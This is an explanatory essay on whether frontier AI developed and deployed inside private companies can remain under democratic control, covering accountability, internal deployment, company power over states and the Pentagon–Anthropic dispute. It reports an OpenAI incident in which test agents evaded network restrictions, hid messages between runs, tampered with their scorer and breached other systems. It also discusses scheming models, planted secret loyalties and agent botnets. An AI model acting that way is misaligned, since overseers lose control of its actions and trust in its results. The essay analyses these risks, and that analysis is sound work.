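# Can AI Built and Used Inside Private Companies Stay Under Democratic Human Control?

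## What democratic human control of AI means

Democratic human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people affected by AI systems keep the final say over them, mostly through elected representatives and through courts and regulators that act under law. This does not require a vote on every engineering decision, because voters already delegate most of the work of government and stay in charge as long as they can find out what their delegates did, argue about it and replace them. Whether people can keep this kind of control over AI has become a practical question because a few private companies build the most capable systems and use them for their own work.

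Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which training adjusts until the output is useful. Most people know models as chatbots, but the companies increasingly run them as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions themselves, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent's actions take effect as it works. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, so it can keep running long after the person who set it up has moved on to something else.

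### Three questions in one phrase

"Democratic human control" covers three questions: whether people or AI systems decide, whether many people have a say or only a few, and whether anyone can still change a decision once its effects begin to show. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

If a chief executive commands a perfectly obedient model, one that does only what the executive asks and stops on request, a person is clearly in control. But if the executive uses the model to build a stronger one, or to decide which questions millions of users may ask it, those users have no more say than if the model had made the choice alone. Obedience may even make matters worse, because an executive who depends on hundreds of engineers has to consider that some of them might refuse, and an obedient model removes that check. Research that makes AI follow instructions reliably is valuable,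 but it doesn't settle whose instructions AI should follow.

Talk of what "humanity" should do about AI tends to blur this. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) reviews Matthijs Maas's 600-page book on global AI governance and objects that the word "we", which appears more than 400 times, hides large differences among states, international institutions and technology companies. Chesterman argues that a few private companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, but may have little incentive to use them toward a common end.

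Suppose instead that an elected government approves whatever a model recommends. The ministers won a fair election and sign every decision. Taking advice is compatible with democracy, and ministers have always relied on civil servants and economists whose work they could not redo. But these ministers never refuse a recommendation, because they lack the time to read it, the staff to draft an alternative or the knowledge to see what it leaves out. The government is democratic only in form, since voters can replace the ministers but their successors will sign the same documents.

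A decision can also be made by humans, democratically, and still leave later voters unable to change it, including people who were too young to vote at the time. Suppose a country debates openly and at length whether to publish the weights of a powerful model so that anyone can download and run it, and a majority votes yes in a referendum. A year later, the same voters learn that the model helps people do something terrible, and they vote to withdraw it. The second vote can't undo the release, because copies are already on machines all over the world.

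People can keep control even when an AI system makes the decisions. A city council might let one set the timing of its traffic lights, with no human approving each change, and keep the old fixed schedule ready. The system could make thousands of decisions a day, and the council would still be able to take them all back by evening. This works only while the old schedule still suits the roads and someone on the staff remembers how to run it, so the power to reverse a decision needs upkeep as well as a legal basis. Human agency, meaning people's effective power to understand, make, refuse and reverse the decisions that shape their lives, depends on all three questions.

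### What counts as control

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". These people and institutions must also answer for failing to act when they should have. Under this definition, being allowed to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a halt does not by itself give someone control.

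The requirement for identifiable people excludes a committee that agrees on a decision for which no particular member is responsible. The condition about time excludes an audit that arrives after the training run is over. The last condition excludes an official who can stop a system but faces no consequences for never doing so. When a decision can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, it is under control only if somebody could have blocked or limited it beforehand.

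The definition also gives a way to test whether the ministers who sign everything are in control. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as more informative than the number of times anyone used the emergency stop. A government that has considered a thousand recommendations from a model and altered none may have received excellent advice, but it has no evidence that it could have decided otherwise.

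What the definition does not settle is whether the control is democratic. A chief executive with a working stop button, who answers to a board of directors for failing to use it, could satisfy every clause. The paper's own proposals go further and add supervision from outside the company. (Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. The definition stands or falls without the tools.)

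Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the system must be changed or stopped. Institutional control depends on technical control, since an order to stop a system is useless if the engineers cannot carry it out. But technical control can exist without institutional control. Anthropic's published rules for its models, for example, forbid them ever to resist shutdown. A model that follows this rule is easier to shut down, but the rule does not settle who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, or whether the order would stand if people learned that a competitor was pressing ahead.

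Both kinds of control failed in an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount it from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate, tampered with the program that scored them, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

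That was a failure of technical control, but there was also an institutional failure. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Presumably someone at OpenAI had the authority to halt the tests, but for about two months the people with that authority did not understand enough to see a reason to use it. OpenAI eventually stopped the activity, but in the UN panel's view this gives no assurance about more capable systems.

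### Explaining a decision and being accountable for it

Answering for a failure to act is the part of the definition that is easiest to fake or to mistake for something weaker. AI companies explain themselves a good deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues, following the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, distinguish answerability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence. Whoever receives the explanation must be able to order a correction, require a remedy, change the institution or impose a penalty. They argue that recording who took a decision does not provide accountability if the record can change nothing.

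Two disclosures from the end of 2026 show that companies can explain a lot about their AI without becoming accountable to the public. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but judged that shared safety measures justified this. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that each company adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Outsiders learned a lot from these posts, but each company chose what to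 publish and when, and the proposed commitments would be self-imposed. Members of the public who thought a limit was too generous could do no more than object.

Holding people responsible for outcomes can also distort their decisions. Surgeons whose reputations depend on their death rates can lower them by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager who faces punishment for every bad outcome will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge how a person made a decision: whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass such a review. The researchers concede that this only reduces the problem, because a complex failure cannot always be traced to one decision or one person.

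It also matters who can impose the consequence. A safety manager whom the chief executive can dismiss is accountable to the chief executive in the full sense. To be democratic, however, the chain of accountability has to reach people whom voters can question and remove, or people who enforce rules that an elected legislature can change.

### Why control matters before anything goes on sale

A regulator of toys or medicines can mostly wait until a company wants to sell a product. That approach works poorly for AI because the companies that make it are also its first users. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI for its own work, including models it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, set up with access to the company's private code and infrastructure to speed up its software development.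 Companies may also use such systems to moderate content or analyse users' private behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the world's most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them, for high-value tasks such as automating AI research.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that they top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on 206 professional tasks, also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and reports an impressive improvement in Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger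 models that they have not released. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, and a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), describes the November model as a marked jump beyond Fable 5.2. OpenAI's data end with an internal model that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places a further gap beyond GPT-6.2.

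When a company uses such a model to help build its successor, decisions that look like ordinary office management become more important. Letting an agent edit training code, choose experiments or check other agents' work also affects how much of the next model the company's staff will understand. The model's faults can also carry over to its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is particularly concerned with "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such a system could influence the next one if it took part in the research. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given the uncertainties about alignment (making AI act as people intend). In recursive self-improvement, AI develops better AI, which in turn develops better AI. A public release is, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, the last of potentially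 hundreds of decisions, so a government that first examines the finished product has missed the earlier ones.

Company reviewers may be getting less time to examine AI systems. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figure is an imperfect guide because it doesn't measure what a model gains in later training, and Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Still, institutional control includes having time to decide, and a company's reviewers can lose that time even if they keep their authority.

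Outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally. Regulators can learn about a product on sale from customer complaints and independent tests. Internal use produces no comparable signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, and regulatory frameworks vary widely in whether they cover it. Even where they do, it can be unclear which changes to a system require a new assessment. Companies can reasonably run most private software without consulting voters, but that is hard to justify for OpenAI's agents, which reached another company's systems during internal tests, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies, and offers figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the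 company's agents and where its computing power goes.

Withholding a powerful model from release keeps it away from outsiders who would misuse it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies over reserving future frontier models for internal use. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that the unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The published curves support the claim that stronger models exist, but they cannot confirm the fears about containing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Whatever withholding does for safety, it also has a political drawback, because the company's own staff would go on working with abilities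 that no ministry or voter could use or examine without the company's permission.

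## The argument that AI companies will set the terms for governments

If a company's staff work every day with AI capabilities that no ministry has, the company may in time be able to tell the ministry what to do. People who expect this describe two routes. A single company could pull far ahead of its rivals within months, so that the state has to rely on it for protection. Or governments could, over years, come to depend on a few suppliers for so much of their work that refusing a supplier's conditions becomes impractical, even if no supplier is far ahead of the others. The fast route requires several uncertain events to happen in sequence, whereas the slow route requires much less and parts of it are already visible.

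### From a few months' lead to a dependent state

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is already true in software security, where models now find so many weaknesses in important programs that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Cotra expects that auditors will need AI against automated fraud, readers against AI-generated propaganda, and police forces against drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere. Eventually, every military would depend on AI for protection against other militaries' AI.

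Governments that depend on AI do not yet have to depend on one company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, and Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. A government that distrusts one company's model can use another's to check it. This works only while the models are about equally capable, and they may not be once AI does much of the work of AI research. The faster research goes, the larger the gap in capability between the leader and a rival three months behind.

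Cotra sees a good chance that if one company leads by a few months around the time AI matches people at AI research, it would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Ordinary institutions could not defend themselves against these systems, even with other companies' models. People might have to rely on the same AI they need protection from, which is Claude in Cotra's example.

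The police and the armed forces would then depend on one supplier, which could exploit this in two ways. It could sell them a model it had trained to be loyal to the company's values or the chief executive's orders instead of the ordinary chain of command. Cotra compares the result to a US government run entirely by foreign double agents. Or the company could refuse to sell. Its staff would have a vast workforce of superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field), and Cotra finds it plausible that they could use it to rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

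The argument applies even if the AI does exactly what the company wants. In that case the company has excellent technical control, but public institutions have lost the ability to order a change. Cotra also worries about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but treats that as a separate danger. Cotra acknowledges that much depends on "takeoff speed", the pace at which AI would go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. If that takes a decade, rivals and regulators have time to respond, and the argument loses most of its force.

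### Fewer people to refuse

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process paperwork, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out three risk factors that would weaken this protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI that appears to serve its institution, and that AI might pass the loyalty on if it helped to build later models. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems.

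All three factors appear in Cotra's argument. A company that keeps its best model to itself has exclusive access, and a company that sells the army a model loyal to the chief executive has built in a singular loyalty, or a secret one if the army doesn't know. *AI-Enabled Coups* also raises the possibility that a few people with access to a company's training process might plant a secret loyalty without telling the board, the investors or most of their colleagues. The three factors could also help a president or a general, so they are reasons against entrusting AI to any small group, not only to a company. They describe how a coup might work, but not how likely one is.

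Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described AI companies, including his own, as a source of danger. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) concerns AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling AI companies the "next tier of risk" after discussing authoritarian governments. These companies control large data centres, train the models and know best how to use them. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and Amodei writes that the companies could use their products to brainwash these users. A few weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's discomfort that so much power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident".

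By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was comparing AI companies to the East India Company and the businesses of America's Gilded Age, which captured the state or took on some of its functions. The essay concludes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks. It also says that professionally trained people are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an illegal order, a point close to the first risk factor in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

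It's hard to know how much weight such warnings deserve. Calling one's own company dangerous seems to go against one's interests, but it also tells investors how powerful the product will be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slower development, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. The reasons Amodei lists are better evidence than a chief executive's endorsement of them, since anybody can confirm that the companies own the models and have the users.

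### What a three-month lead could be worth

A small calculation shows why Cotra cares so much about speed. The starting pace is real, but the accelerations are assumptions, so the results are illustrative.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. The best score on it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. Suppose one company has that lead over a rival, and each company's progress becomes ten times faster once its models reach a certain threshold of research ability. When the leader reaches the threshold, it starts gaining almost 12 points a month, while the rival still gains little more than one. The gap grows to 14 points after one month, 24.5 after two and 35 after three, when the rival reaches the threshold too. Both then move at the faster pace and the gap stays at 35 points, though the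 rival has never been more than three months behind.

At the old pace, 35 points would have taken two and a half years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If progress becomes only three times faster, the gap grows to 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at the old pace, and the comparison looks strained. Nobody has shown how much advantage either gap would give in a conflict, because the index measures performance on tests.

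The most doubtful assumption is that the rival gets no benefit from AI research tools until its own models cross the threshold. The rival might buy the leader's latest model, hire the leader's staff or read its papers. In this simple setup, the gap when the rival crosses the threshold equals 3.5 points times the leader's speed, divided by the rival's speed before crossing.

| Leader's speed after the threshold | Rival's speed before the threshold | Gap when the rival crosses | Same gap at the old pace |
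|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | unchanged | 10.5 points | 9 months |
| 10 times | unchanged | 35 points | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 3 times | 11.7 points | 10 months |
| 10 times | 5 times | 7 points | 6 months |

A tenfold acceleration is therefore much more alarming if the rival gets no acceleration than if it manages a fivefold one. The calculation also assumes that the faster pace is steady. If the leader kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening even after the rival crossed the same threshold.

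### How close the followers are

Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. That speedup would be between the two accelerations in the example, although a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into points on the index.

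But Amodei also describes the change as starting across the industry. If the leading companies speed up at about the same time, the leader doesn't get the period alone at the faster pace that the worst case requires. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch's index, so several months of faster progress have not yet produced a runaway leader among publicly available models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open model trailed by five points on Epoch's index. Mozilla's own estimate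 of the lag, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is about 4.4 months.

These figures allow a check on the worked example. At the example's rate of 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months, which agrees well with Mozilla's estimate. But Epoch equates its average gap of 8 points between open and closed models to about four months, while the example's rate would make it nearly seven. Converting months into points is therefore imprecise, and an answer could be off by a factor of almost two even without any assumption about acceleration.

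Mozilla also finds that open models have been improving faster than closed ones, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They may well not continue, since the gap has tended to reopen whenever a company releases a new closed model. Mozilla also has an interest in the result, having championed open software for decades.

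Cotra's argument starts from the fact that the top companies are close, so short leads alone are not an objection to it. Critics would have to argue that followers will keep benefiting from the leader's progress once it accelerates, and that depends on what the leader releases. The rankings also leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. A company that stopped selling its best models would deny its rivals the tools that helped them keep up, and outsiders might not find out how large its lead had become. For this reason, one of Cotra's two remedies is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other is to have companies train models to obey the law rather than the company.

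A government could instead try to keep several companies level. Cotra doubts this would work, partly because it is hard to engineer precisely and partly because a tighter race leaves each company less slack for keeping its AI under control. A close race would therefore protect people from a dominant company but increase the risk that a company loses control of its AI. Amodei (2026) raises a related problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a leading company can pull the others more forcefully towards safer practices but admitting that being ahead also accelerates the field. The essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the worked example, limiting the leader to three times its old pace would cut the largest gap from 35 points to 10.5.

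### From better AI to power over a state

Even if the lead does stretch to two or three years' worth of progress, the company still has to turn it into a way to make a government obey, and much of that work happens outside a data centre. In defining powerful AI, Amodei allows that it may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it works with. An AI system might design a new missile over a weekend, but someone must then order the materials, build the machine tools, assemble the missile and test it, probably more than once. This takes time and is difficult to hide from a government that can send inspectors or police. AI research also has a physical bottleneck, because a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to share the same chips to test them. That makes the tenfold case harder to reach, but not impossible.

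Cotra's argument is more convincing about cyberattacks than about new military hardware, because cyberattacks need no factories and could come within the few months that a lead lasts. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was writing about agents that act against their makers' wishes, but a company that told its agents to do this would have the same capability and more control over the targets.

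Even so, a company that could damage a country would not necessarily be able to govern it. If it shut down the banks, it would ruin its own customers, and the police could still arrest its executives. The subtler scenario, in which the army unknowingly buys a model designed to serve its supplier, avoids these problems. But armies buy things slowly, and this scenario requires the army to adopt one supplier's model throughout its operations before the supplier's intentions become known.

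A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up the revenue from selling it, while still having enormous bills to pay. Anthropic accepted some of that loss in April 2026, when it declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, allows that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm made the decision alone, without public deliberation or accountability to anyone. The episode shows that a company can already choose which organisations get a strategically important ability first, though not that it could afford to withhold its best models for years.

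Governments would probably also intervene. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch controlling releases and the values that companies train into their models. Cotra's prediction would then fail because officials had seen the danger coming. But voters might not be much better off because, as Linch adds, this would also concentrate power.

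The government's speed also matters. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, while in the worked example the gap grows from 3.5 points to 35 in three months. An executive branch can act faster than a legislature, but only if its officials know what has happened, which they would have to learn from the company or from someone inside it.

### Dependence without a runaway leader

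A company can also come to set terms for a government slowly, as the government grows dependent on it, even without a large lead. Suppose a national tax agency adopts an AI model to check returns for fraud. In the first year this is an ordinary purchase. By the fifth, the agency has rewritten its procedures around the model, stored its records on computers rented from the supplier, and let go most of the people who used to check returns by hand. The supplier then changes its terms, perhaps by raising the price or refusing to let the agency use the model in certain investigations. The government is still sovereign and could switch suppliers, but it would lose a year of enforcement, so it will probably accept the new terms.

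Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how companies gain such a position. Training advanced models requires chips, data centres, electricity and specialist staff on a scale that few firms can finance. Better models attract customers, whose payments fund more infrastructure. The same firm may rent out the computers, develop the model, put it into office software and collect data on how people use it. A customer that has adapted its data, working methods, security and staff training to one supplier faces high costs if it leaves.

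Governments can also have fewer independent suppliers than they appear to. Several models may run on the same company's cloud or need the same company's chips, so if a ministry buys from three AI developers as a precaution, an outage or contract change at one cloud company might still affect all three. Without computing power comparable to the AI companies', universities cannot reproduce or challenge what the companies claim about their models, and when they accept the companies' computing credits, they depend on the firms they ought to be examining.

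Individuals also become dependent on AI companies. Stanger emphasises that people who switch to a competitor cannot take with them the months of conversations and corrections that made their assistant useful. Stanger wants them to have the right to move this history, as they can already move a phone number between networks. Without that right, someone who dislikes a company's new rules can object only by starting again somewhere else.

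Few people read the terms of service that contain these rules. The terms can decide what research is allowed, how long the company keeps data, which content is acceptable and when the company may suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance, because a private contract then has effects similar to public rules about who may use a road or a library. Governments are customers too, as the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude showed. This kind of dependence gives power to identifiable companies, whereas in gradual disempowerment human influence declines without anybody taking it.

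Stanger reports that one frontier AI company has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider, and that analysts expect the biggest cloud companies to spend about $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026. Spending on this scale makes it harder for a newcomer, including a government, to build an alternative. Revenue has also grown, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August.

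The $250 billion commitment is weaker evidence that AI developers can dictate terms to anyone. Stanger describes a new architecture in which the firm that trains the model also owns the infrastructure it runs on, but a company that promises such a sum to a cloud provider evidently does not own all the computers it needs. It depends on a powerful supplier and needs paying customers every month to meet the bill. If any company can set terms for everyone else, it may be a cloud company or a chip maker.

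### When dependence becomes a problem for democracy

The most direct objection to the slow route is that models compete with each other. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich, at a fraction of the price. In early 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1 caused great excitement, but they think nobody used it for economically valuable work. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, now processes over 40 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) a day, twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. If models become a commodity, a ministry can easily switch from one to another.

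A ministry could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. The supplier can't switch off a downloaded model or change the terms halfway through an investigation. Being three or four months behind the best models hardly matters for checking tax returns, but it might matter a great deal for defending a power grid against the newest attack tools. The slow route is therefore weakest in routine administration and strongest in security, where a government can't settle for the second-best model and where Cotra's argument also applies.

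Cheaper models still depend on the other layers, though. An open model needs chips and data centres, and many customers will rent them from the same few cloud companies. Stanger describes a chip that NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in May, powerful enough to run a model approaching the frontier on a home computer. But if the vendor writes the permissions of the agent on that computer and can revise them later, the owner still has little authority over what the agent does.

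Modern governments also routinely depend on private firms for electricity, medicines and aircraft, and they regulate those firms anyway. According to Marciniak, dependence on a private provider puts people's rights at greatest risk when four conditions coincide: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected can't get those decisions effectively reviewed. A water company meets the first two conditions almost by definition, but it usually doesn't meet the others, because a regulator inspects its accounts and customers can appeal.

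Legislators can change the last two conditions without building data centres, which makes the slow route easier to reverse than it seems. On this view, size alone is not the problem, and people affected by a company's model could have no way to question its use even if the model were perfectly accurate. Marciniak's article reviews existing research and does not measure how often the four conditions coincide in practice.

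The companies also depend on governments. Marciniak describes how Ireland's utility regulator adopted new rules for connecting data centres to the electricity grid, Ohio introduced special tariffs for them, and a Chilean environmental court required an assessment of one project to include the effects of climate change. None of these bodies needed a frontier model to make its decision. But companies can choose where to build, so a small country that insists on strict conditions may lose the data centre.

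Governments increasingly lack the knowledge they need to govern AI. Chesterman argues that governing it well depends on expertise, infrastructure and technical choices that companies increasingly control. A minister may have the legal power to forbid something and still have to ask the company whether forbidding it would be wise. This way of setting terms is less visible than anything in Cotra's account, and it could happen with several evenly matched companies if they all gave the same advice.

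The East India Company, which both Amodei and Stanger mention, is a useful comparison, but it only partly supports their argument. The company collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people, yet it still owed its existence to British law. Parliament regulated it repeatedly, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. That was more than ninety years after the company won the right to tax Bengal, and the people of Bengal had no vote under either the company or the Crown.

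## The argument that governments still hold the stronger hand

The East India Company had armies abroad, but Parliament could still take India away from it because its directors, headquarters and charter were all in London. AI companies are more exposed because they have no armies. The leading American ones keep most of their engineers in a few cities, and their models run in data centres too large to hide. A determined government can send police into a company's buildings and have a court freeze its bank accounts within a day.

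Governments also control much of what the companies need to grow. A new data centre can't open without a connection to the electricity grid, and officials in Ireland and Ohio have used this to set conditions on new centres. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so officials can restrict who may buy them. Government agencies are valuable customers and can set terms by contract without a new law. In an emergency, the American president can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, to make a company supply what the government says it needs.

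The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* adds that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can match, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them. That may be a good reason to want governments to prevail, but it doesn't show that they would, or that voters would benefit if they did. The best evidence on both questions comes from a dispute over two clauses in a contract.

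### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. Anthropic relied on the military to follow these terms, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

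In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy commercial records about millions of people could never employ enough analysts to read them all, but it could use a model to do so. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were arguing about who had the right to refuse such uses, not about any planned operation.

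On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk to the military, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

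Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. The military got six months to switch.

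Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The Strategist found it confusing that OpenAI claimed the same safeguards the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic, and Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, and by June the Pentagon was also testing Google's models, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But several technology trade associations, along with OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

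### How the courts divided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has it.

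Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. An email from Michael to Amodei about the draft contract was especially awkward evidence for the government. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here," on 4 March, the day after the formal designation.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of technology a mission depends on. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had made a similar point before the appeals court in Washington, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that doesn't trust a company can stop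 buying from it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

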